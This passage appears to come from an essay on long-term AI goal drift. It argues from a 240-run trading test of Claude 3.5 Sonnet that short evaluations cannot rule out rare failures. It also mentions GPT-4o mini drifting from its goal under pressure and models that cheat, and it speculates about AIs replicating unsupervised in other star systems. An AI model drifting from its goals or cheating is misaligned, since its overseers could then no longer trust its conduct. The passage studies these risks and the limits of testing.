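A perfect record in a short test can't rule out slow drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs of the tests that made it switch goals. If the runs are independent, this rules out a failure rate above about 1.25% per run with 95% confidence, since 0.9875²⁴⁰ is about 5%. At that rate, a goal would have about a 1 in 290,000 chance of surviving 1,000 such tasks. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a billion, researchers would need about 3 billion runs without a failure. Even those runs would cover only situations the researchers had thought to simulate, and a discovery in physics could raise questions about a goal that no test had included.

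Failures are hard to extrapolate as well. GPT-4o mini drifted under pressure, but models released soon afterwards hardly drifted in the same market. Short experiments are better evidence of how drift can happen than of how often it will. If AIs still learn from one another's outputs in a million years, traits may spread between closely related AIs, but AIs that redesign themselves might no longer learn this way.

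Selection in these experiments also differs from competition between lineages, because people can discard a model that cheats before it has any successors. They could not do this to AIs replicating on their own in another star system.
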